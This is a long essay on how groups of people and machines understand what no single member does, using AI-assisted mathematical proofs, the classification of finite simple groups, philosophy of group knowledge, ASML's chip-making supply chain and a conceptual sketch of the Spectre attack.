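The published accounts differ mainly in how they treat those 600 pages. Rubinstein posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages the day after that, written with the help of three AI systems. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and works through the simplest case of the construction in full. He reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. He calls the text a working draft, and it is useful as one because the hypotheses are in classical language, so a number theorist can see exactly what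 is missing.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December with a short derivation. Holtz shows that an average over the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on reveals any zero to the right of the line, so one need not control the surplus for every *x*. This simplifies what was already the easier part of the proof. Holtz restates the remaining arithmetic estimate in a cleaner form but acknowledges that the paper does not derive the required bound.

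Liu's text, from the end of November, runs to about 700 pages, and Liu claims that it leaves nothing out. It follows the order of Sernau's readable edition and covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, using only results from the existing literature and none of the Lean code. Liu acknowledges that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models helped with drafting, reasoning, checking references and auditing. Liu also thanks Kaiwen Jin for pointing out an error, so at least one other person has looked closely at part of the text. Liu does not report that anyone has read all of it, which would take an expert seven weeks at 20 pages a working day.

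The Lean check does not cover Liu's text, so a mistake there could mislead people trying to learn the argument from it. Even so, Liu's account is the most promising of the three for a specialist, who can start with a chapter on a familiar topic and compare it with known results.

There is also some evidence that the method can be applied to other cases. On 29 November, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released proofs of the corresponding hypothesis for many Dedekind zeta functions, which are the counterparts of the zeta function in larger number systems. Both proofs use theta lifts and determinants, as the original does, but reach the result differently. Applying an explanation to a changed case is part of understanding why a result holds, and here it took nine days. It is harder to say how much of that ability belongs to people, because AI models helped Liu with the Dirichlet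 paper and AxiomMath develops AI for mathematics.

Most explanations for readers outside the field have so far also come from machines. Casey Dunn had the model Fable 5.2 write *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive introduction with a chapter on the proof. Fukui mentions a guide in which AI agents go through the compact edition unit by unit. No human had refereed it. Such guides may well be accurate, but newcomers cannot tell, and few people can yet correct them.

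### Results that experts took in quickly

Mathematicians digested some other AI results of 2026 much faster. In July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials and their Jacobian determinant, which measures how much a map stretches small regions. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is a constant other than zero, another polynomial map undoes the original one. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. A polynomial map with such a determinant is a counterexample if it sends two different points to the same place, because then no map can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao noted that the example is extremely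 quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Even this result needed some digestion, because checking the polynomials shows that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain how anyone could have thought of them.

The startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November. The conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials in many variables, each equal to 1 or −1. If such a polynomial always lies between 0 and 1 and is not nearly constant, at least one variable must have a noticeable influence on its value. These polynomials describe how likely a quantum computer is to answer yes after reading a few items of data. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum one on most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential item. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis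 Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had already gone through the proof and understood it. They had known for years what the theorem would imply and could concentrate on the one missing step.

Two results about the zeta function itself are a closer comparison. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts was on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Häggström (2026) notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* This is the weaker claim that all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. Number theorists could read the manuscript from the first day.

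It is easier to trace how specialists took up the other result. In August Alpöge and Ralph Furman published a proof that more than two thirds of the zeros (leaving aside those at the negative even numbers) lie on the critical line and are simple, meaning they do not repeat. Claude had found the result while trying to prove the full hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model wrote a paper on its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and Furman then studied the work and its relation to earlier results. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites Lamzouri's new proof of the theorem, from September, and a slightly stronger result by Knausgård, from October. One would expect such work if specialists had understood the method well enough to change it.

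Length explains part of the contrast, but Sernau's group cut the Riemann proof by more than 99 per cent and still nobody could explain it. The order of events probably mattered as much. In August two number theorists worked through the argument before publishing it, but in November the code came out first, so the people who would have to explain it started on it the same day as everyone else. By early December they had had only two weeks. There is plenty of interest in the proof. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about it in Cambridge, the audience almost overflowed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

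The range of mathematics in the proof will be harder to overcome. The experts who read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof already shared a set of methods. The Riemann proof combines classical work on the primes with theta lifts, Galois representations and several other theories, and few people know all of them well. A specialist in theta lifts could check the third of Liu's six parts and still be a beginner in the fourth, on Galois representations.

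## Whether a group can understand what none of its members does

Suppose six specialists each master one of the six parts of Liu's account of the Riemann proof and take the other five on trust. Each would have good reason to believe the theorem, but none could explain the whole argument. Group theory has been in roughly this position for decades, because about a hundred mathematicians shared the work of a single proof. Philosophers have argued at length about who knows such a result, but have paid less attention to who understands it.

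### Knowing something through other people

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never read the studies and could not judge them if they did. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that their belief is still rational, because they have good reason to think that somebody else has the evidence, and nobody lives long enough to gather the evidence for everything. This reliance on evidence that other people hold is called epistemic dependence, and experts are subject to it even in their own fields.

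Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups then divided the analysis, and one of them spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. The groups isolated the 47 events they were looking for from 300,000 interesting ones. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it.

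Hardwig reduces such research to a pattern with five people:

1. A knows that *m*.
2. B knows that *n*.
3. C knows that A knows *m*, and that *m* implies *o*.
4. D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that *n* and *o* together imply *p*.
5. E knows that D knows *p*.

Suppose there is no other way to find out that *p*, and nobody has checked anyone else's part. Does anybody know *p*? If D and E do, they know it "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. If knowing requires having the evidence, then the five know *p* only as a group. A third option, which Hardwig finds unattractive, is that nobody knows *p*. Much of modern science would then not be knowledge.

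The dilemma depends on a premise that Hardwig defends separately, that E's reasons for trusting D are not evidence for *p*. He argues that the case for *p* is no stronger after E learns that D has evidence than it was before. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this premise, which lets him accept Hardwig's point about dependence while avoiding the paradox. Almassi seems right. A reliable expert's word makes *p* more likely from the hearer's point of view, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature even to someone who doesn't know how thermometers work. The expert's word adds little for someone who already has the studies, but E doesn't have them.

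So E can know *p* on second-hand evidence, but that evidence does not make E understand why *p*. A person can acquire a belief by being told it, while learning to explain, adapt and repair something usually takes study and practice. The first half of Hardwig's dilemma is therefore much easier to accept for knowledge than for understanding. For understanding, that leaves the second half, in which the group understands what its members do not.

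### Whether groups know things

The philosopher Alexander Bird rejects the summative view, on which what a group knows is just what its members know. Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, set out his three conditions for a group to count as a knower. The group must produce statements, it must have a mechanism that makes those statements likely to be true, and the statements must feed into its actions or further inquiries. The scientific community meets all three through its publications, its peer review and the later work that builds on those publications.

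In Bird's best-known example, Dr N. publishes a discovery in a peer-reviewed journal, but nobody notices it, and N. dies. Bird holds that the scientific community still knows the result, because anyone who needed it could find it in the literature. Jennifer Lackey replies that the community is only in a position to know it.

Lackey holds that a group has a justified belief only if some of the members responsible for its beliefs hold it themselves. In one of her cases, the 47 members of a United Nations commission separately enter data into a computer. The computer works out that the Latino birth rate in the United States is rising and automatically sends this conclusion to a newspaper, but no member is aware of it. Lackey argues that if the commission then voted on extra funding for programmes for Latinos, the members would vote no because they would see no reason for it. It would be strange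 to credit the commission with knowledge that has no influence on what it does.

Hiller and Randall answer that a show of hands is the wrong way to draw on this knowledge. A person caught off guard may also fail to use something they know. If the commission had agreed beforehand to vote for the funding should the computer report a rise, its action would have fitted its knowledge. That is a fair defence of group *knowledge*, but it works only for questions that somebody anticipated, whereas understanding shows when the question is new. Hiller and Randall themselves stress that groups usually have narrow aims and are organised to serve them.

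Dr N.'s discovery shows the same difference. One can reasonably say the community knew the result all along, since a library can store a result and the evidence for it. But it would be odd to say the community understood the result in the years when nobody alive could have answered a question about it. If understanding is an ability, someone, or some combination of people and machines, must be able to exercise it.

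### A crew that could repair and adapt

Ships' navigation teams are a good place to look for such a combination. When a large naval vessel enters harbour, several people work out its position together. Some sight landmarks and report the direction of each as a three-digit number. The plotter turns each number into a line on the chart. Two lines would fix the ship's position, but the team always takes three, which normally form a small triangle. If the triangle is large, one of the numbers is wrong.

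For *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins watched such teams on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error, but the members detected and corrected virtually all of the errors before they left the team. The plotter's triangle helped them do this, and so did the order in which sailors learn the jobs. Sailors start with the simplest jobs, such as taking sightings, and move on to the jobs that use the results. So the person who notices a bad number has usually done the job that produced it, and can guess what went wrong. Seifert and Hutchins doubt that anyone designed the career path for this purpose.

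A team can also adapt in ways that none of its members has worked out. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a ship on which an important piece of navigational equipment broke down while it was entering a harbour. The crew had to do extra calculations by hand and had no agreed way of dividing them. After a chaotic search, they settled into a stable arrangement that looks like one a good designer would have chosen. Much of it arose as each person adjusted to the demands he could see from his own position. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did.

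This crew could adapt to a changed case and repair its mistakes, but it did not pass the third part of the test, which is explaining. While the new arrangement was taking shape, no member could have explained why it worked, and the crew could explain it only through a member. The case is therefore clearer evidence of group skill than of group understanding. It also suggests that groups succeed at repair because their members' knowledge overlaps. Mathematicians who work on different parts of a very long proof often share much less knowledge.

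### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime size, the alternating groups, 16 further infinite families, and 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

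The plan of the proof is simpler than the proof's length suggests. Like the four-colour proof, it starts by assuming a smallest counterexample, which here is the smallest simple group missing from the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that every finite simple group, apart from the cyclic ones, has an even number of elements. The missing group therefore contains an involution, a transformation that undoes itself when repeated. The elements that commute with this involution form a smaller group, its centralizer. Since no smaller simple group is missing, every simple group inside the centralizer is on the list. The rest of the proof shows, for each form the centralizers can take, that the missing group is on the list after all.

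There are many forms, and different people worked on different ones. Daniel Gorenstein, who in 1972 had drawn up a programme for dividing the work, announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one large case was still unfinished. It concerned the quasithin groups, which are small in a technical sense that makes the general methods fail. Geoffrey Mason had written about 800 pages on them but had neither finished nor published the manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004, with a proof that 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) puts at 1,221 pages.

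An expert reading 20 pages each working day could finish 15,000 pages in about three years. The greater obstacle is the training that each part requires, and the people who had it were growing old. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon had begun a second-generation proof, which reorganises the argument in one series of books. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. In 2015 Stephen Ornes reported in *Scientific American* that the few remaining specialists were hurrying to finish the new proof while they still could. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, the latest with a younger co-author, Inna Capdeboscq.

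### What the formal proof found

Computers have now checked the older proof. By August 2026 a team based at Tsinghua University had formal proofs of four theorems on the way to the classification (*FormaTheoria*, 2026). Hardwig's pattern has five people, while the longest chain of dependence in the Tsinghua team's network of 30,298 statements is 458 layers deep, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The team also had to reconcile two classic texts whose definitions conflicted. Such conflicts are a danger whenever one specialist relies on another's theorem without knowing how it was proved.

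Axiom released a formal proof of the entire classification on 26 October. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. At ten seconds a line and 40 hours a week, a person would need about 60 years to read it. The formalization, described by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, followed the first-generation proof, so it also tested what the original mathematicians had published. Most of the mistakes were small, such as misprints and forgotten conditions, but Axiom considered 34 departures from the published record serious enough to single out.

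The worst error was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, defines a missing simple group as "unbalanced" if the centralizer of some involution contains a normal subgroup (the kind one can divide out) with an odd number of elements greater than one. Such a subgroup makes it harder to identify the whole group from the centralizer, so the theorem lists all the groups in which this can happen. John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that is false for PSL₂(49), a group of 2-by-2 matrices over a number system with 49 elements. The theorem is true, and Axiom's team repaired the proof with Lyons and Solomon, using a new theorem that builds on Solomon's work from 1976.

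Between them, group theorists could explain the plan of the classification and most of its parts. They could adapt the argument, as the second-generation proof shows, and repair it, although the quasithin case took two decades. They were weaker at finding faults. Walter's mistake went unnoticed for 40 years, until machines worked through the whole proof. A navigation team would have caught an equivalent mistake within minutes, because the next person uses each number immediately and knows how the last person produced it. Later group theorists could use Walter's theorem without going back to its proof, and because the theorem was true, using it caused no errors that might have alerted them to the mistake.

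The community seems to have understood the classification, though less securely than its members supposed, and together with its machines it now seems to understand it better. The repair is good evidence for this, because the agents' line-by-line work exposed the false claim and the replacement drew on ideas Solomon had published half a century earlier.

Before the formal proof in October, the deaths of a few specialists could have left mathematicians unsure whether the theorem was proved. Now that a program can repeat the check, only the ability to explain and use the proof is at risk. Some formal work may help to preserve that ability too. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) builds eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 exceptions from codes, lattices and geometries. The work keeps the symmetries that group theorists work with, so that others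 can reuse them.

### A proof that stayed inside a small circle

The abc conjecture shows what can happen when a proof does not spread through a community at all. It concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c* of whole numbers with no common factor, and the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 5, 3 and 2, and their product is 30. The conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than this product. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, only finitely many such sums have a *c* larger than the product raised to that exponent.

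In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, and on many of his earlier papers. A small circle of mathematicians, most of them close to Mochizuki, studied the theory and said they understood it. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix left convinced that the proof had a gap at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper.

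The theory compares measurements made in different copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that if one identifies the copies consistently, the inequality that the proof needs is no longer useful. Mochizuki replied that the copies must be kept distinct and that Scholze and Stix had simplified the theory into a different one. His institute's journal published the papers in 2021; Mochizuki, its chief editor, took no part in the decision. Few number theorists outside his circle changed their minds.

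The circle may have understood something the rest of the profession did not. Its members could explain the theory to one another, and in 2022 five of them, including Mochizuki, published sharper versions of its results, which looks like adaptation. But the new results also depend on the disputed step, so they could not persuade anyone who doubted it. The missing evidence was an explanation that let a competent outsider get past Corollary 3.12. Agreement among a group's members that they understand a proof does not establish that they do, because a shared mistake would produce the same agreement.

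Hardwig says that when experts disagree, a layman has no good way to choose between them and should suspend judgement if possible. People outside the field were in this position. In 2025 Mochizuki himself took up the idea of settling the dispute in Lean. A check in Lean could show whether the disputed step follows. But even if it showed that the step does follow, very few people would be able to explain the theory.

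### Mistaking other people's knowledge for one's own

Individuals are also poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported 12 studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 graduate students at Yale rated their understanding of 48 items, mostly devices, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four devices work, such as a zip or a flush toilet, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and remained below the original level after a pointed question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

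The drop was much smaller, or absent, when people had to name capital cities, retell the plots of films or describe procedures such as baking biscuits, so the students were not simply overconfident about everything. One likely reason for the larger drop with devices is that people mistake being able to see and use a device for knowing what happens inside it. The students' ratings went up again once they had read an expert's explanation, so the experiment does not show that devices are too hard to understand.

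Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb tested a more social explanation in 2016. In four experiments, people read about made-up natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows without a source of light. Some read that scientists had fully explained the phenomenon, and others that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither version included an explanation, but people rated their own understanding higher when they had read that scientists understood the phenomenon. In the second experiment, the effect disappeared if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People apparently gave higher ratings because they thought they could get at the scientists' knowledge.

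An article in The Psychologist explains such results by saying that people live in a community of knowledge and fail to separate what is in their heads from what is outside. It adds that much of human understanding is only awareness that the knowledge is out there. This counts too much as understanding, because a person who knows only that somebody can explain a glowing rock cannot explain it. The awareness still helps people work out whom to ask, which is useful if the person they ask has the explanation.

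Experts can be wrong about that as well. In a 2003 interview, the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre recalled asking group theorists about the quasithin case. They would tell him that it was not a gap, only something nobody had written up yet, and mention the unfinished 800-page manuscript. If one of them had tried to write out the argument step by step, as the Yale students did with the zip, the missing part would probably have been found much sooner.

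## How a chip gets made when nobody knows all of it

The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups could have read one another's papers with enough effort. Most of the people who make a processor could not, because a chemist who develops coatings and a programmer who writes compilers have almost no training in common. Factories nevertheless make millions of working processors. Even much simpler products depend on knowledge that no one person has.

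### Pencils and prices

Read (1958) argued in *I, Pencil* that nobody knows how to make an ordinary pencil. The wood came from cedars in California and Oregon, and the graphite from Ceylon. A factory mixed the graphite with clay from Mississippi and baked the mixture at 1,850 °F (about 1,010 °C). The eraser contained a rubber-like product made from rapeseed oil and sulphur chloride. Read also counted the people who made the loggers' saws and grew their coffee, which brings the contributors into the millions. The president of the pencil company has only a tiny part of their knowledge.

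This is true if making a pencil includes making everything that people use along the way. But many people can understand a pencil without being able to make one alone. A chemist at the factory, for example, may well understand why graphite leaves a mark (its atoms lie in flat sheets that slide off onto the paper) and why more clay gives a harder pencil. The chemist can then explain the pencil, adapt the recipe and fix a bad batch without knowing how to grow coffee.

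Most of the contributors never meet, and few of them are trying to make pencils. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) had already explained how prices can coordinate such people. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive. People who use it then economise or turn to substitutes, and they don't need to know why the price rose. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. Prices also reflect knowledge that no central office could collect in time, such as which ship has empty space this week.

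Hayek was concerned with how people share out resources, and prices help much less with making parts fit together. A rise in the price of tin gives a manufacturer a reason to look for another solder, but somebody still has to know which alloys melt at a temperature the circuit board can survive.

Prices can also be a poor warning of shortages when there are few sellers. ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on advanced chips, uses magnets that contain rare earth metals. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, the company began preparing in early 2024 for the limits that China placed on exports of these metals the next year. ASML's *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* describes how closely the company watches scarce materials and its suppliers' production. Hayek's tin users did not need to know why tin was scarce, but a company that needs a particular magnet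 may find none for sale at any price.

### Watchmakers and rooms

Engineers make parts fit by dividing a system into modules, which people can build and test separately. Each module has an interface, the limited description that others need to use it. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a story about two watchmakers to show how much work modules can save. Hora and Tempus both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so Hora loses only the sub-assembly in hand when interrupted.

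Let *p* be the chance of an interruption at each step, and *E*ₙ the average number of steps needed to fit *n* parts together without one. To fit *n* parts, a watchmaker first has to fit *n* − 1 and then try one more, and with probability *p* has to start again. So *E*ₙ = *E*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + *pE*ₙ, which gives

*E*ₙ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1)/*p*.

If *p* is 1 per cent, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, at about 10.6 steps per assembly, so he needs only about 1,170 steps and is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000, because he allowed only about five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts succeed and take ten steps.

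Separate parts also make faults easier to find. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at the right setting. Engineers have the same advantage when they can test each module separately.

Few real systems divide into parts as cleanly as this. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak, but not zero, between them. One example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. Over a few hours, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over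 several days, each room's temperature depends on the others only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Those readings serve as the interface, because a person studying one room needs no other information about the rest.

Simon thought that many natural systems have this structure. Chip engineers have had to create it.

### The layers of a chip

The work of making a processor falls into layers, and the specialists in each rely on a simplified description of the layer below.

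| Layer | What its specialists know | What they can usually ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Device physics | How electric fields control the current through a transistor, and why some current leaks when it is off | What the circuit computes |
| Process steps | How to deposit, print, etch and polish thin films with very few defects | What the finished product is for |
| Design kit | How to describe a factory's transistors and layout rules in files that designers can use | What customers' circuits compute |
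| Standard cells | How to arrange a few transistors into a small, fast logic gate | How the factory makes the transistors |
| Logic design | How to build adders, memories and control circuits out of gates | Where each transistor goes |
| Instruction set | Which operations programs need, and what result each must give | How a particular processor carries them out |
| Software | How to turn a task into instructions | Almost everything about the hardware |

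Suppose a programmer writes a line that adds a tax to a price. A program called a compiler translates the line into an instruction to add the numbers in two registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. The instruction set specifies what the sum must be and what happens if it is too large for the register. It lets the processor's designers choose the circuit, so a program from ten years ago can run on a newer processor.

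Logic designers describe the adding circuit in a hardware description language, and software chooses the gates and places them on the chip. The simplest adder works like school arithmetic, where each digit's sum depends on the carry from the one before. If each carry takes 20 picoseconds, adding two 64-digit binary numbers takes about 1,280 picoseconds. But a processor that runs at 4 gigahertz has only 250 picoseconds between ticks of its clock. Designers therefore use circuits that work out for whole groups of digits at once whether a carry would pass through. To design these circuits, they need to know how long each gate takes, but they don't need to know the physics behind the delay.

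They get those delays from a library of standard cells, which lists each cell's size, delay and power use at several temperatures and voltages. One common cell is the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Designers could build any logic circuit from this gate alone. It uses four transistors. Two in series connect the output to ground when both inputs are 1, and two in parallel connect it to the supply voltage when either input is 0.

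The cell designers in turn rely on a design kit from the factory. It contains models of the current through each kind of transistor, minimum widths and spacings for the wires, and programs that check a layout against these rules. The kit gives designers at other companies what they need without revealing the factory's recipes.

The recipes begin with a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer. *The world's most complex machine* (Works in Progress, 2026) describes how workers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and wash away the exposed areas. They then etch the bare silicon with charged gas and fill some of the resulting features with metal. The finished chip consists of many layers of these patterns.

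Facts about the lowest layers sometimes matter to people working at the top. Cutting the leakage through a conventional transistor tenfold requires changing its gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts at room temperature. This limit comes from the thermal motion of electrons, so a better manufacturing process cannot remove it. It kept engineers from lowering supply voltages as fast as transistors shrank, and in the mid-2000s the resulting heat largely stopped the rise in clock speeds. Designers put several processor cores on each chip instead, and programmers who had ignored the hardware for years had to learn to split their programs between cores.

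### The machine that prints the pattern

The finest patterns must be printed with light of a very short wavelength, and only ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can do this. They use light of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the best machines of the previous kind (Middleton, 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*). The width of the smallest printable feature is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the optics can gather and focus. The first EUV machines had a numerical aperture of 0.33 and could print features about 13 nanometres wide. ASML has raised the aperture to 0.55 in its newest machines, which reduces that width to about 8 nanometres.

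The machine makes its light by dropping 50,000 tiny droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber and hitting each one twice with a laser, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into an extremely hot plasma that gives off the light. Glass absorbs light of this wavelength, so the machine has to use mirrors. Each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. A single layer would reflect only about 1 per cent of the light, Winston notes in the newsletter *Frontier*. Even a full stack absorbs roughly 30 per cent, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections, and the people who make the laser have to compensate for the loss.

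Different companies make these parts. The German company TRUMPF supplies the laser, which it says amplifies a pulse from a few watts to tens of kilowatts. Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source in which the laser hits the tin. Zeiss, another German company, makes the optics. ASML designs the machine as a whole and assembles it. In 2025 ASML had about 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, and it bought about 80 per cent of its materials and parts from other companies.

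It is hard to say how many parts the machine has. Works in Progress gives more than 100,000 components, and TrendForce reports that the Zeiss optics account for over 35,000, but TRUMPF (2025) counts more than 450,000 parts in its new laser alone. Most likely, the smaller totals leave the laser out or count whole modules as single components, since the laser being a new model can hardly explain the difference. Simon observed that it is somewhat arbitrary where one stops dividing a system. The number of parts is therefore a poor measure of how hard the machine is to understand, which depends more on how many of them a person has to consider together.

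ASML has kept that number down since its early years. It lacked the money to make everything itself, so it bought the optics and motors and divided its machines into clearly defined modules. German engineers warned its managers that they would lose control. But when a module broke down in the PAS 5500, which ASML launched in 1991, technicians could replace it quickly at the customer's factory. This helped persuade IBM to buy the machine.

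A change to one module can force changes in others, so good engineers look for changes that don't. Around 2000 Nikon, then a leading maker of chip-printing machines, tried to print smaller features by using light of 157 nanometres. Ordinary lens glass absorbs that light, so Nikon had to make lenses from calcium fluoride, a brittle crystal that tends to crack under heat. Burn Lin of the chip manufacturer TSMC suggested keeping the existing 193-nanometre light and putting water between the lens and the wafer. Water shortens the light's wavelength by a factor of 1.44, to about 134 nanometres. This was shorter than the wavelength of Nikon's new light and required no new lens material. Nikon abandoned its project in 2005.

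ASML could not always avoid such knock-on effects. The wider mirrors in its newest machines would normally have required larger masks, the plates that carry the pattern. To spare mask makers this change, engineers designed optics that shrink the pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other. The masks stayed the same size, but each exposure covers only half the usual area, so designers of very large chips have to join two exposures. Zeiss had to build new machines to measure how smooth the mirrors were, according to MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard* (2024).

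The modules also interfere with one another. Silicon Canals gives the example that a more powerful light source produces more heat, which can shift the optics and spoil the alignment. Engineers from different companies worked together on such problems. ASML and TSMC staff worked so closely on an early EUV machine that a TSMC director called them "one team". They redesigned the droplet generator and the way the laser hits each droplet. The new droplets were about half the size but gave as much light, and because they threw off less debris, the mirror that collects the light lasted longer. Bits&Chips (2025) reports that TRUMPF also had to reorganise its engineering when it began to develop lasers for ASML.

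The companies also tied themselves together financially. ASML took a 24.9 per cent stake in the Zeiss company that makes the optics. In 2012 it sold 23 per cent of its own shares to its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, to pay for EUV development. Nobody could yet buy a machine fit for mass production, so no market price could guide their work. Hayek's price mechanism helps people coordinate once there is something to trade, but these companies first had to find out whether such a machine could be built.

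### Why integrators know more than they make

*Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt, 2001), a study of aircraft engine control systems, found that companies whose products combine many technologies need more knowledge than they use in what they make themselves. This is why ASML needs to know how to make mirrors even though Zeiss supplies them. Sending Zeiss a specification and checking the delivery would be enough only if modules and interfaces worked perfectly.

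They give two reasons. Technologies develop at different speeds, so a part that has improved quickly may no longer suit the others. Parts also affect one another in ways that nobody can predict from their separate descriptions. Both problems arise in EUV machines. In 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, which should be ready for mass production by 2030, according to heise online. ASML's staff will not make the mirrors, but they need to know enough about them to judge how the extra power will affect the optics.

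*Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* adds that deciding whether to make or buy a product is different from deciding whether to develop or buy the knowledge behind it. A company can stop making a part and still employ people who understand it. Letting those people go saves money until the part has to change.

In the engine study, Brusoni and colleagues linked looser ties between engine makers and their suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Yuichiro Mukai points out in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System* (2014) that electronic controls had been coming in gradually during the period they classed as mechanical and hydraulic. This weakens their account of when and why the ties loosened, but not their reasons for thinking that integrators need extra knowledge.

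Drawing on a detailed study of engineering design, Brusoni (2005) argues in *The Limits to Specialization* that even modular products need companies with broad knowledge, which can identify a complex problem and get a solution adopted. The ship's navigators who caught one another's errors had a similar advantage, since most of them had done the job that produced the numbers they were using. An integrator's engineers have rarely polished mirrors, but they know enough to notice when a supplier's figures don't make sense.

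### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed that programs could steal secrets from most of the world's computers by exploiting two ordinary features of processors. Testing the layers separately had not revealed the problem, because each layer met its specification.

One of the features is guessing. Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of times as long as an addition. If the next step depends on that value, the processor guesses what it will be and carries on. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. The registers and memory then contain what they would have contained without the guess, which is all the instruction set requires.

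The other feature is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. It speeds up the next access to the same data without changing the data. The instruction set generally does not specify how long an instruction takes.

The attack called Spectre combines these features. Imagine a program that holds a list of 16 public numbers, while a secret number lies elsewhere in its memory. When somebody asks for a position in the list, the program checks that the position is no higher than 16, reads the number there, and uses it to look up an entry in a table of 256. An attacker can then learn the secret as follows:

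1. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor comes to guess that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker asks for a false position that points to the secret, at a moment when the processor has to fetch the list's length from slow memory.
3. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads the secret, say 83, and fetches entry 83 of the table.
4. The length arrives, the check fails and the processor discards its results, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
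5. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry. Entry 83 comes back fastest, so the secret is 83.

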